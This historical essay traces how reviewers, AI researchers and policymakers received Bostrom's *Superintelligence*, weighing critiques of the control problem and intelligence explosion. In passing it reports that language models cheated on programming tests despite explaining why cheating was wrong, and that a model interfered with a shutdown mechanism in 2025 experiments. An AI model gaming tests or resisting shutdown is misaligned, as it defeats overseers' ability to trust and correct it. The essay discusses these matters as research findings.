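Laboratory heads have not entirely replaced philosophers and university academics at official hearings. More recently, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights invited two professors, Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy, to help it "gaze into the future" of AI. Mollick studies how people use AI at work. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who had been writing about how to confine a superintelligence since before Bostrom's book. His invitation suggests that the argument is still presented at official hearings, but by speakers with technical credentials.

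Even so, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy conversations often treated artificial general intelligence as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy (quoted in Fisher and Severini). Her testimony is some evidence that *Superintelligence* did not directly persuade Washington's officials in 2014.

The documents therefore contain little evidence that the book influenced policymakers directly. This is only moderate evidence against the claim, because speeches and declarations rarely have footnotes and ministers' advisers seldom publish lists of what they read. The missing citation matters more in the Commons report, where members cited almost everything else. Fisher and Severini write that the book hugely influenced "elite opinion" on existential risk. They could be right about executives and researchers, and officials could have learned of the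 danger from those people. Such indirect influence is plausible through Altman and Gates, who had recommended the book before they signed the 2023 statement, but less plausible through Hinton, who said that progress in his own field had changed his mind.

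## How reviewers and AI researchers judged it

Reviewers had to give reasons for their opinion of *Superintelligence*, which executives and ministers seldom did. The first reviews, in two national newspapers, took the book seriously before any famous technologist had praised it. Clive Cookson reviewed it in the *Financial Times* on 13 July 2014 and Caspar Henderson in *The Guardian* on 17 July, more than two weeks before Elon Musk mentioned it on Twitter. Its publication by Oxford University Press presumably helped it get the newspapers' attention.

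### A hard book about a serious risk

Cookson, the *Financial Times*'s science editor, complained that the language was sometimes opaque, which he attributed to Bostrom's background as a philosophy professor. But he was convinced that the risk was large enough for society to start thinking about how to give future machines good values. Henderson was more skeptical. He pointed out that existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense, and that people in the 1960s had also expected AI to overtake them. Still, he thought it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility.

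*The Economist*'s reviewer found Bostrom had to spend much of the book speculating, but thought the arrival of a second intelligent species would matter enough to deserve hard thinking, even if it seemed remote. Tom Chivers of *The Daily Telegraph* called the book hard to read but rewarding. The four newspaper reviewers mostly accepted that the subject deserves attention, which is all Bostrom asks for in his first chapter. Ronald Bailey, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, went further and agreed that Bostrom had made a strong case for calling the control problem "the essential task of our age".

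Bostrom writes in the preface that he tried to make the book easy to read but doesn't think he "quite succeeded". Chace, who writes about AI for general readers, quoted this passage in *Book review Superintelligence* as proof that Bostrom could write very well, but regretted that the search for precision so often led him into "an overly academic style". Chace also objected to unexplained words such as "modulo", "percept" and "irenic". A popular-science blog gave the book three stars in July 2014 and warned that it was not really popular science. Its reviewer thought the first few chapters would suit everyone but the rest read more like an undergraduate textbook.

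Academics had less trouble with the book's style. Joel Thomas, in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, found the writing clear and praised Bostrom for avoiding overly technical jargon. In the review *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, Thorn, a philosopher in Düsseldorf, called the book a relatively easy read for anyone trained in philosophy and more accessible than most articles in philosophy journals. Thorn planned to teach a course from it at a chapter a week.

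Bostrom probably lost readers because the book was difficult. If the blog's reviewer was right, many people would have given up before they reached the chapters on the control problem. But a newspaper review summarizes the argument in a page of ordinary prose, so people could learn it without reading the book. It is harder to tell whether the prose also earned the book respect. Reviewers who complained about the prose often respected the book, but they may have taken its difficulty as a sign of seriousness or respected the argument in spite of it. Cookson and Chace both described the academic style as a fault, and neither gave it as a reason to trust the book.

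Bostrom's careful qualifications did not always come across to readers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote one of the most detailed critiques of the book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He noted that Bostrom never commits himself to a probability of disaster, but thought the book's tone suggested a probability of at least one half. Less careful readers probably also inferred a figure that Bostrom had avoided giving.

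### Journal reviewers on the reasoning

Bostrom uses the term "null hypothesis" for the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. Brundage thought the book had demolished that view. He complained that many newspaper columnists had tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing things that current AI could not do. He thought this missed the point, because keeping an advanced system safe might take decades of preparation.

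He was less sure about the intelligence explosion, and cited three people who doubted it. Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate abilities, so there is no single thing to improve and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, had found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it improve faster. If so, the extra effort after Bostrom's crossover might achieve less than Bostrom expected. Yoshua Bengio thought AI research might hit a "wall" because some problems get exponentially harder. He suggested that the same wall might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than people, are not superintelligent.

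Brundage concluded that settling the matter would require a much better account of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved. His praise deserves some weight because he wrote the review as a doctoral student at Arizona State University, before he joined Bostrom's institute.

Thorn agreed with Bostrom that there are credible reasons to regard AI as a significant risk to humanity's future. His main criticism concerned how a machine should form beliefs. Bostrom was fairly relaxed about this because reasoners who start with different opinions tend to converge as evidence accumulates. For example, one machine might give a hypothesis a 10 per cent chance and another 90 per cent. Both then make the same ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. These observations multiply each machine's odds by 2^10, or 1,024, raising the first machine's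 estimate to about 99.1 per cent and the second's to about 99.99 per cent.

Thorn pointed out that this assumes both machines already know what counts as an observation. If they both relied on a broken sensor, they would converge just as quickly on something false. He called his objection a quibble, but if he is right, building a safe machine is harder than Bostrom thought. Bostrom hoped that a machine could work out for itself what people want, and it would need sound standards of evidence to do so.

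Sheldon Richmond, reviewing the book in the journal *Philosophy*, judged it more realistic than Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Bostrom had tried to distance himself from Kurzweil's kind of forecast, and he seems to have succeeded with at least this reviewer.

### Support from AI researchers

Stuart Russell and Nils Nilsson both endorsed the book for its publisher. Russell compared it to a chart of submerged rocks, and Nilsson wrote that every intelligent person should read it. Publishers ask for such endorsements and print only the favourable ones, so these show that respected researchers were willing to attach their names to the book, but not how many others would have refused. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) likewise lists prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, without showing how many did not. One of those listed was David McAllester, whose work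 had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue and who thought it inevitable that machines would eventually design better versions of themselves.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reviewed the book for the magazine *Axess*. In an English version on his blog, Haggstrom (2014) called the book "terribly important" and promised further posts because he had much more to discuss.

The most direct statement about the book's effect on the field is in a doctoral thesis, Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Leike wrote that serious researchers had avoided discussing human-level AI for decades and that "crackpots" had mostly filled the gap, which damaged the subject's reputation further. He credited Yudkowsky with helping to popularise the dangers, but wrote that Bostrom "gave the topic credibility through his well-researched and carefully written book". He did not mention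 Oxford or Musk's endorsement in that sentence, though he described Musk's donation soon afterwards.

Leike was not a neutral observer, since FHI and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had both helped pay for his travel, and he went on to lead safety research at OpenAI. His thesis also suggests that the subject's reputation had begun to recover before 2014. The well-known scientists he listed as discussing human-level AI seriously by then included Chalmers, whose paper came out in 2010, and two AI researchers who had each written about it in 2012, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Leike's supervisor, Marcus Hutter.

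### Whether intelligence needs a definition

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning specialist then at the University of Sheffield, found the book frustrating. In a long 2016 critique, he complained that Bostrom never defines intelligence and so can switch between different aspects of it to suit his argument. Lawrence himself defined it as using information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task.

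Lawrence argued that human intelligence depends on how little people can communicate. He estimated that a brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second but can communicate only about 100 bits a second, a ratio of 10^13 to one. For an ordinary computer with a fast connection, the ratio is about ten to one. People therefore spend much of their thought guessing what others are thinking, and Lawrence suspected that emotional intelligence comes from this. If so, a machine might be unable to match people's emotional intelligence without accepting the same limits on communication, and no machine could outperform people at everything.

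Lawrence also thought that uncertainty would limit any intelligence. If small errors in a forecast double every day, a machine with measurements a thousand times more accurate could predict only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. His point applies well to plans that depend on predicting a complicated world years in advance. It is less reassuring about a direct contest with people, where predicting ten days further ahead than an opponent could be decisive.

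Lawrence thought it contradictory to call a machine superintelligent if it does something idiotic, such as using up the universe to count paperclips. Under the orthogonality thesis, such a machine would be cleverly pursuing a foolish goal. But whether it counts as superintelligent depends on the definition. Bostrom's older definition of superintelligence included "general wisdom" as one of its abilities, and a wise machine would presumably not care so much about paperclips. The book's definition omits wisdom, which makes its position more consistent but gives critics reason to ask what "virtually all domains of interest" covers. FHI invited Lawrence to give a seminar on his objections.

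Davis had criticized the same weakness on different grounds. He thought the first three chapters were the best survey he had seen of the paths to superintelligence. But he objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity with no clear upper limit and writes equations for its growth. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, and replied that the argument for a fast takeoff depends on it. He also doubted that more intelligence would always bring more power. Bostrom compares people facing a superintelligence to mice facing people. Davis asked whether people might be more like mice facing an elephant, which has a far larger brain but does not rule mice.

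Davis also wrote that running a program faster only saves time, since a machine one-tenth as fast can do all the same things by taking ten times as long. Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that saving time is the advantage Bostrom fears. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years' work in an hour and 2,700 years' work in a day. Bensinger conceded that the advantage would shrink if a discovery first required building a particle accelerator.

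Bensinger noted that Bostrom offers the equations for illustration and accepts that one could describe a mind by many separate abilities. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't fully answer Davis. If the equations are only illustrations, Bostrom's expectation of a fast takeoff rests mainly on his judgement about how hard each improvement will be.

Russell replied to a stronger version of the objection, the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell pointed out that chimpanzees beat people on some tests of short-term memory. By Kelly's reasoning, people are not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not protect chimpanzees, which survive only because people let them.

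### Davis on the difficulty of ethics

Davis's most original objection was that Bostrom had misjudged which problems are hard. Bostrom writes that a programmer would have to define moral terms through the basic operations of a computer, and uses the difficulty of computer vision to show how daunting this is. Davis replied that computer vision is a central problem of AI, so Bostrom was already assuming that somebody would solve it. He thought an ordinary understanding of ethics would be "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine good at manipulating people would need this understanding anyway, because it would have to know what they found shocking. He could not see why it would then be hard to make the machine follow the morality it understood.

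Davis suggested choosing some admirable people who had died, so that the machine could not influence them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine could learn about them from their biographies. He claimed only that this would stop a machine from killing or enslaving everyone, not that it was a complete moral theory. He distrusted Bostrom's idea of letting a superintelligence search for a better morality, because it might conclude that humanity deserved to be replaced. He said he would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even 1700.

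Bensinger replied for MIRI that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Its makers could ask it to work out what Gandhi would want, but they would need a reason to trust the answer before relying on it. He argued that they would also find its progress harder to check in ethics than in vision, because people disagree about the right answers in ethics.

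Language models have since given both Davis and Bostrom some support. They learned a great deal about what people approve of simply by training on text, as Davis's proposal requires, and they did so before they could manage long projects unaided. This understanding was easier to achieve than Bostrom's comparison with vision suggests. But getting models to act on it reliably has remained difficult. Models that could explain why cheating was wrong still cheated on programming tests.

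Although Davis criticized Bostrom, he was also willing to restrict AI. He wanted every robot to have an off switch that it could not reach, perhaps connected to a small grenade. He also did not object to rules stopping research well short of human intelligence, modelled on the guidelines that biologists drew up for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975. But he rejected Bostrom's assumption that nearly all-powerful machines are part of humanity's future and that the task is to give them the right morals. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he still disagreed with Bostrom about power and the difficulty of ethics.

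### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's use of expert surveys and commissioned one of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main association of AI researchers sent one question to 193 of its fellows in March 2016, asking when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Some fellows let Etzioni name them as respondents, including Geoffrey Hinton and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate human experts, but the published totals do not show how either answered.

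Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5 per cent of the fellows thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *MIT Technology Review* published his article that September with a subtitle claiming that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. They added that the headline could just as well have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

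Etzioni's results also agree with those he was criticising. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey mostly thought that even human-level machines were decades away, so anyone who shared their opinions in 2016 would have chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni's question also attributed to the book a demanding definition of superintelligence, close to that of Bostrom's earlier papers. The definition included "general wisdom", and some fellows may have answered "never" because they doubted that a machine could be wise.

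Dafoe and Russell also made a weak point when they wrote that more than half of the top researchers in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, because only 29 of the 100 had replied. Their better argument was that it mattered little when superintelligence would arrive. They thought the book had made an impact because Bostrom explained clearly why superintelligent machines might do great harm and why people should prepare early. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

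In his November 2016 response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he stood by his call for data. The two sides disagreed little about dates, but they did disagree about whether a danger more than 25 years away deserved attention.

### Searle on consciousness

The philosopher John Searle reviewed the book in *The New York Review of Books* in October 2014. He was famous for a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle argued that computers, like the man, only arrange symbols without understanding them. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes his conclusion that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle thought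 a machine could not decide to kill anyone because without consciousness its malice would not be real.

Hibbard, an American computer scientist who had long written about AI safety, replied that the danger comes from what a machine does. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian without wanting anything, and Bostrom's argument does not require malice either. In *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor noted that Searle had considered this reply, but found Searle's answer unconvincing. Searle compared human thought with a spell-checking program and drew a conclusion about every possible computer.

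The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) found Searle persuasive about what makes human minds special. He may be right about that but wrong about the risk. When a language model interfered with a shutdown mechanism in experiments in 2025, the mechanism failed whether or not the model really wanted to keep working.

### Cegłowski on clever people

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, answered Bostrom in an October 2016 talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He listed six premises that he thought the argument needed: thinking minds exist, brains are made of ordinary matter, minds far better than human ones are possible, computers can still become much faster, an artificial mind would work at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself. He found several of these easy to accept, and thought that anyone who accepted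 all six would end up predicting disaster.

Cegłowski then asked his audience to look at the believers from outside. (Roughly) Daily (2023) reprints his comparison with visitors to a remote compound who meet people in robes and beads. Even if nobody can refute these people's arguments, the visitors should still suspect a cult. Cegłowski thought AI risk looked much the same, since it promised immortality and a god that programmers could build, and he called it "Religion 2.0". He believed it attracted clever people because it made cleverness the most important force in the universe and gave programmers the leading part in history. He worried most about "AI cosplay", his term for powerful people who believe in superintelligence starting to behave as they imagine a superintelligence would.

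Yorick Wilks, a British AI researcher, argued in a Gresham College lecture that science fiction, another influence unrelated to evidence, had helped to inspire the revival of the idea in Bostrom's book (Wilks, 2019).

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) divides the talk into 22 arguments and answers each. Cegłowski had said, for example, that a machine might need years of experience to become intelligent, as children do. The reply was that machines can pool experience. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day for 250 days a year would need 20 years to reach 100,000 visits, but Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours. A machine that learned from a year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice.

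MIRI responded to the comparison with a cult by saying that strange appearances are useful evidence only until one has heard the arguments. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost. MIRI's reply works for readers who can judge the arguments, but Cegłowski's point was that clever people overestimate their ability to do that. An executive with no training in AI has good reason to consider who is making the claim.

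By then, however, judging the idea by the people who took it seriously gave a mixed picture. Russell, Hinton and Eric Horvitz did not belong to an isolated sect, and MIRI could name them among those people. Cegłowski's explanation fits Altman, who hoped that people might one day upload themselves, better than it fits newspaper reviewers who found the book hard to read and had nothing to gain from its conclusion. It also doesn't show whether the idea is true. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended Cegłowski's talk nearly ten years later.

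### Timing objections after 2025 and 2026

Objections based on what AI could not yet do have held up worst. Etzioni pointed out in 2016, according to Inverse, that no program could pass an eighth-grade science test and that the best had scored below 60 per cent. In 2019 a program built by his own institute scored over 90 per cent on the multiple-choice part. In November 2026 the maintainers of Lean certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* argued much more recently, in a similar way, that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories.

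Advances in AI have dated two of Cegłowski's claims. He doubted that systems that improved mainly by training on more data would ever improve themselves, but their successors now do a growing share of AI research. He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it by experiment. Researchers can now test parts of it, including whether models resist being shut down, but not the full takeover that Bostrom describes.

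Etzioni's fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. The 25 years in his question run until 2041, so it is too early to judge the rest of their answers. His claim that anything later was beyond the foreseeable horizon looks much weaker now that AI companies openly plan for superintelligence. In a later article he proposed waiting for "canaries", achievements such as fully self-driving cars that would warn of human-level AI. A contributor to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people should start worrying sooner if human-level AI would follow soon after the warning. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities by 2025.

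Progress surprised some of Bostrom's defenders too. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two of them wrote that they expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did. They wanted research to begin at once because they thought it would take decades. Bengio was among the doubters in Brundage's review, but Asterisk's *Why Worry?* lists him and Hinton among the pioneers who have since publicly expressed concern.

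Progress in AI has not refuted the objections about power and competition. Davis could still argue that a machine might be brilliant at mathematics without being able to overpower anyone. Hanson doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world, and the facts so far fit his view. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models of similar strength, and the best Chinese models were only some months behind. Bostrom would reply that he expected one project to pull ahead only after machines were doing most of the work of improving themselves.

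## Comparison with similar warnings

Other writers published much of Bostrom's warning before July 2014, and several have since. Comparing how readers received them gives a rough idea of what his book gained from its style, its Oxford connections and its date. Kurzweil reached a wide audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, though he was mostly optimistic. Yudkowsky set out the dangers in his 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) put the argument for an intelligence explosion into numbered premises. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out in October 2013, and the following May Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) gave readers of *The Independent* a very short version of the warning in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. Urban (2015) explained the subject with jokes and drawings in *The Artificial Intelligence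 Revolution*, on his blog Wait But Why. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Work | Author and publisher | Style | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Inventor; commercial publisher | Popular, with many graphs | Best-seller; AI researchers sceptical |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Non-profit researcher; Oxford University Press | Scholarly essay | Little public notice |
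| Chalmers, 2010 | Philosophy professor; academic journal | Numbered premises | 26 published commentaries |
| Barrat, October 2013 | Documentary maker; commercial publisher | Journalistic | Some newspaper and magazine coverage |
| Hawking and colleagues, May 2014 | Eminent scientists; newspaper | Short and plain | Headlines about Hawking |
| Bostrom, July 2014 | Oxford professor; Oxford University Press | Scholarly, with fables | Monthly science best-seller; famous endorsements |
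| Urban, January 2015 | Blogger; his own website | Jokes and cartoons | Large online readership |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Non-profit researchers; commercial publisher | Blunt | Weekly best-seller lists; mixed reviews |

### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Chalmers

Kurzweil sold a great many books without a university post or an academic style. He also got the attention of AI researchers. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim account of the study that led to the Asilomar meeting, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that some panellists saw "a perception of urgency by non-experts", and gave Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples. One of the panel's groups suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely.

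The word "singularity" may have put off academics more than executives at technology companies. By 2015 Kurzweil was a director of engineering at Google, according to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an extract from a *Washington Post* article. Bostrom's care to avoid the word may therefore have helped him mainly with academics.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is a closer match for Bostrom's book, since it made much of the same argument about control and was also published by Oxford University Press, but few people outside the field seem to have noticed it at the time. Shermer later used the chapter in a magazine column, *Apocalypse A.I.*, to explain how a catastrophe might unfold, but only after quoting warnings from Musk, Hawking and Gates. One column is weak evidence, but it suggests that journalists found the chapter more useful once famous people had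 made the subject newsworthy.

Chalmers, unlike Yudkowsky, had an academic post, and he was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind. He presented his paper in Oxford's Examination Schools on 10 May 2010, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010). He had first given it as a talk at a Singularity Summit in New York. He kept the word "singularity", but distinguished several meanings and said which one he was using. He suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off, and he wanted to bring the idea to philosophers and scientists.

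He succeeded in this. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. They received enough commentaries to fill two issues. In his response, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted 26 commentaries, including nine by academic philosophers and eight by AI researchers. By his count, about 15 endorsed a singularity or leaned that way, and about ten were sceptical. This is not a fair sample of academic opinion, because the journal had invited many of the contributors and they included Kurzweil.

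Chalmers numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong, but only three of the seven outright sceptics among the commentators dealt with the argument in detail. The other four explained why they doubted the conclusion and largely ignored the premises. Two contributors thought people should worry about other things, such as nuclear war or dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

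There is no sign that this discussion reached company heads or ministers, but Chalmers was not trying to alarm them. Much of his paper concerns whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer, and he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Even so, he had at least as much standing among philosophers as Bostrom, wrote in a similar style and had an Oxford audience. But he did not have a book for general readers, and AI was not yet making much news in 2010.

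### Asilomar in 2009 and Puerto Rico in 2015

AI researchers' own meetings offer a better test of timing. The Asilomar panel met at the end of February 2009, after months of discussion by email and phone. According to Horvitz and Selman, the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They added that AI scientists openly described progress in their field as "somewhat disappointing in its pace". The panel was not unanimous. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term outcomes, told Khatchadourian that it felt like "hubris" to be 99 per cent certain that the next fifty years would be safe.

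Deep learning then made rapid progress, though its central ideas dated from the 1980s. Many researchers had moved on to other methods by the time cheap video-game processors and very large datasets made neural networks work well. In 2013 DeepMind described a system that learned to play seven Atari video games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat all earlier programs at six games and people at three.

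Google bought DeepMind after Barrat's book came out and before Bostrom's did, within weeks of DeepMind's Atari results. Executives who could not judge those results could still understand the reported price of half a billion dollars. Google also accepted a condition that nobody would use DeepMind's work for espionage or defence.

At the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015, Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, explained why opinion in the field had changed. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the earlier warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of work.

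This also mattered for planning and reasoning, because researchers had developed many of their methods on the assumption that something else would tell the machine what was around it. In 2005 a driverless car called Stanley had driven around "blind", as Selman put it. A robot that could recognise a cup might now use decades of work on planning to fetch it. Selman also mentioned deep learning, data supplied by large numbers of people, and commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale new to the field. He did not list any book as a reason, although Bostrom was speaking in the same session.

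Selman is a good witness because he helped run the first meeting and had no obvious reason to exaggerate or play down the book's importance. Bostrom was still an outsider to AI research in 2015, so a change in his standing cannot easily explain why researchers had become more willing to listen. But Selman was mainly explaining why researchers expected faster progress, and the book could still have influenced what they feared that progress would lead to.

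The meetings as a whole are harder to compare because different people attended. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, almost all of them AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names nearly 80 people in its group photograph, only five of whom had been on the 2009 panel. The newcomers included Bostrom, several of his Oxford colleagues, Yudkowsky, Vinge and Musk. Eric Horvitz and DeepMind's three founders helped to organise the 2015 meeting. So many of the people there were already worried that the meeting would probably have produced more concern than the 2009 panel even if the technology had not changed.

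The conclusions were also more alike than the two moods suggest. The 2009 panel, though sceptical, wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. The 2015 open letter, reprinted in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), called for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It says that progress in AI made such research timely, and mentions the 2009 panel as an earlier effort. The letter never mentions superintelligence or Bostrom, though the longer list of research priorities accompanying it cites his book. A researcher could sign the letter while doubting that an intelligence explosion would happen.

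More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed the letter at first, and it had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time AAAI's magazine printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Between the two meetings, then, many more researchers came to think that safety research was worth doing soon, but the letter does not show how many had accepted Bostrom's main argument.

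Senior AI researchers would probably have been discussing the technology's long-term effects in 2015 even if Bostrom had never finished his book. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running project to the 2009 panel.

### Barrat and the "buttoned-down" reader

Timing is a weaker explanation for why Bostrom's book had more influence than Barrat's, since Barrat's came out only nine months earlier. Musk recommended both books, but Altman and Gates also praised Bostrom's.

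Barrat's book received a favourable review on a *Scientific American* blog. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing on *The New Yorker*'s website, had doubts about the argument but thought Barrat was right to ask the question. In December 2013 the columnist Matt Miller told readers of *The Washington Post* that he had become "obsessed" with the danger of runaway AI, though he admitted that it sounded like science fiction "or the ravings of a crank". A popular book by a documentary maker had persuaded a national columnist, but he evidently expected his readers to laugh at the idea.

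Both books describe an intelligence explosion and machines that seek resources and resist being switched off. They differ in their authors' standing, their publishers and their styles. Some combination of these differences seems to have helped Bostrom, but the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

Goertzel contrasted Yudkowsky's young enthusiasts with Bostrom's "buttoned-down" adult readers, which suggests that style helps explain their different audiences. He wrote that these themes would "normally reek of SF", but that Bostrom treated them so clearly and reasonably that readers could not help taking them seriously.

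One of Goertzel's examples was the idea that a small elite group should perhaps develop advanced AI in secret. He found this idea implied in Bostrom's book and stated openly in Yudkowsky's writing. He thought the blunter version made the real claim clearer, though an official might well have found it harder to accept. Goertzel also recalled admirers saying that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to make AI friendly, which would have sounded odd to most people outside their circle.

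His contrast is an informed impression, and he did not survey either author's readers. He also weakened it by comparing Bostrom with Chalmers, who in 2010 had given the looser arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil a similar philosophical treatment. If a sober style were enough to win over the buttoned-down world, Chalmers should have done so then.

Goertzel's experience suggests that timing mattered too. For years, when he told people he was trying to build a machine with human-level intelligence, they said he was nuts. By 2015 they were just as likely to ask whether Google had already done it, and they often brought up Stephen Hawking's worry that such a machine would kill everybody. Goertzel attributed the new alarm to AI's recent practical successes. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told him that people had gone from outrage at AI's failure to outrage at its possible success.

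### Hawking's newspaper article

The people Goertzel met mentioned Hawking rather than Bostrom, and the article in *The Independent* helps to explain why. It is only a few hundred words long. It begins with *Transcendence*, a film starring Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman that was then in cinemas, and it uses the word "singularity". Its examples of progress are self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the voice assistants on people's phones. It includes a thought experiment in which an alien civilisation announces that it will arrive in a few decades and humanity simply promises to leave the lights on. The article came out in May 2014, although the Commons committee that quoted it in 2016 dated it to June.

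Hawking and colleagues barely argue for their conclusion. They write that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all", but do not explain why a machine might be hard to control. CNBC still ran the headline "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking", and The Week says that this "got everyone's attention". Three of the four authors were physicists, and Stuart Russell was the only AI researcher. A famous name seems to have done more to get a warning into the headlines in 2014 than expertise in AI, a detailed argument or a scholarly style.

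The article was not independent of Bostrom, since it named his institute as one of the few places doing serious research on the problem. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) says that his concerns have "sparked a busy public discussion" and that Russell and his co-authors have "echoed" his arguments. MIRI was hardly neutral, and the article could not have been a response to the book, because it appeared in May and the book in July. However, Russell had already met Bostrom's circle at Oxford.

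Max Tegmark had put the article together and recruited the other three authors. In April 2014, 33 people met at his home to discuss threats from technology, and decided to found the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark persuaded well-known people, including Morgan Freeman, to lend their names to it. The Week calls him, more than Bostrom, "the person driving the conversation", and presents the spread of the worry as a matter of media relations as much as technology. If that is right, the book's success came partly from Tegmark's energetic promotion, and Bostrom's tone, affiliation, argument and timing do not fully explain it.

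### Urban's cartoons

Urban published the second of his two posts on AI on 27 January 2015. It takes about 78 minutes to read, by the site's estimate, and he introduced it as part of a series called, roughly, "Wait how is this possibly what I'm reading". Little of it reads like scholarship, but the posts spread widely online, and Musk gave Urban a series of interviews for the blog later that year.

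Urban begins with a quotation from Bostrom and then distinguishes, as Bostrom does, between thinking faster and thinking better. A chimpanzee that thought thousands of times faster would still not understand that people had built a skyscraper. Urban draws intelligence as a staircase, with people only a little above chimpanzees, and asks readers to imagine a machine two steps above people. The machine could try to explain its work to people, but they would never understand it.

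Urban also revived the kind of exponential curve that Bostrom had set aside, using the pace of past technology in his first post to suggest that general AI might be closer than it seems. His readers evidently did not need Bostrom's restraint, or any other sign of academic caution, to read several thousand words about superintelligence.

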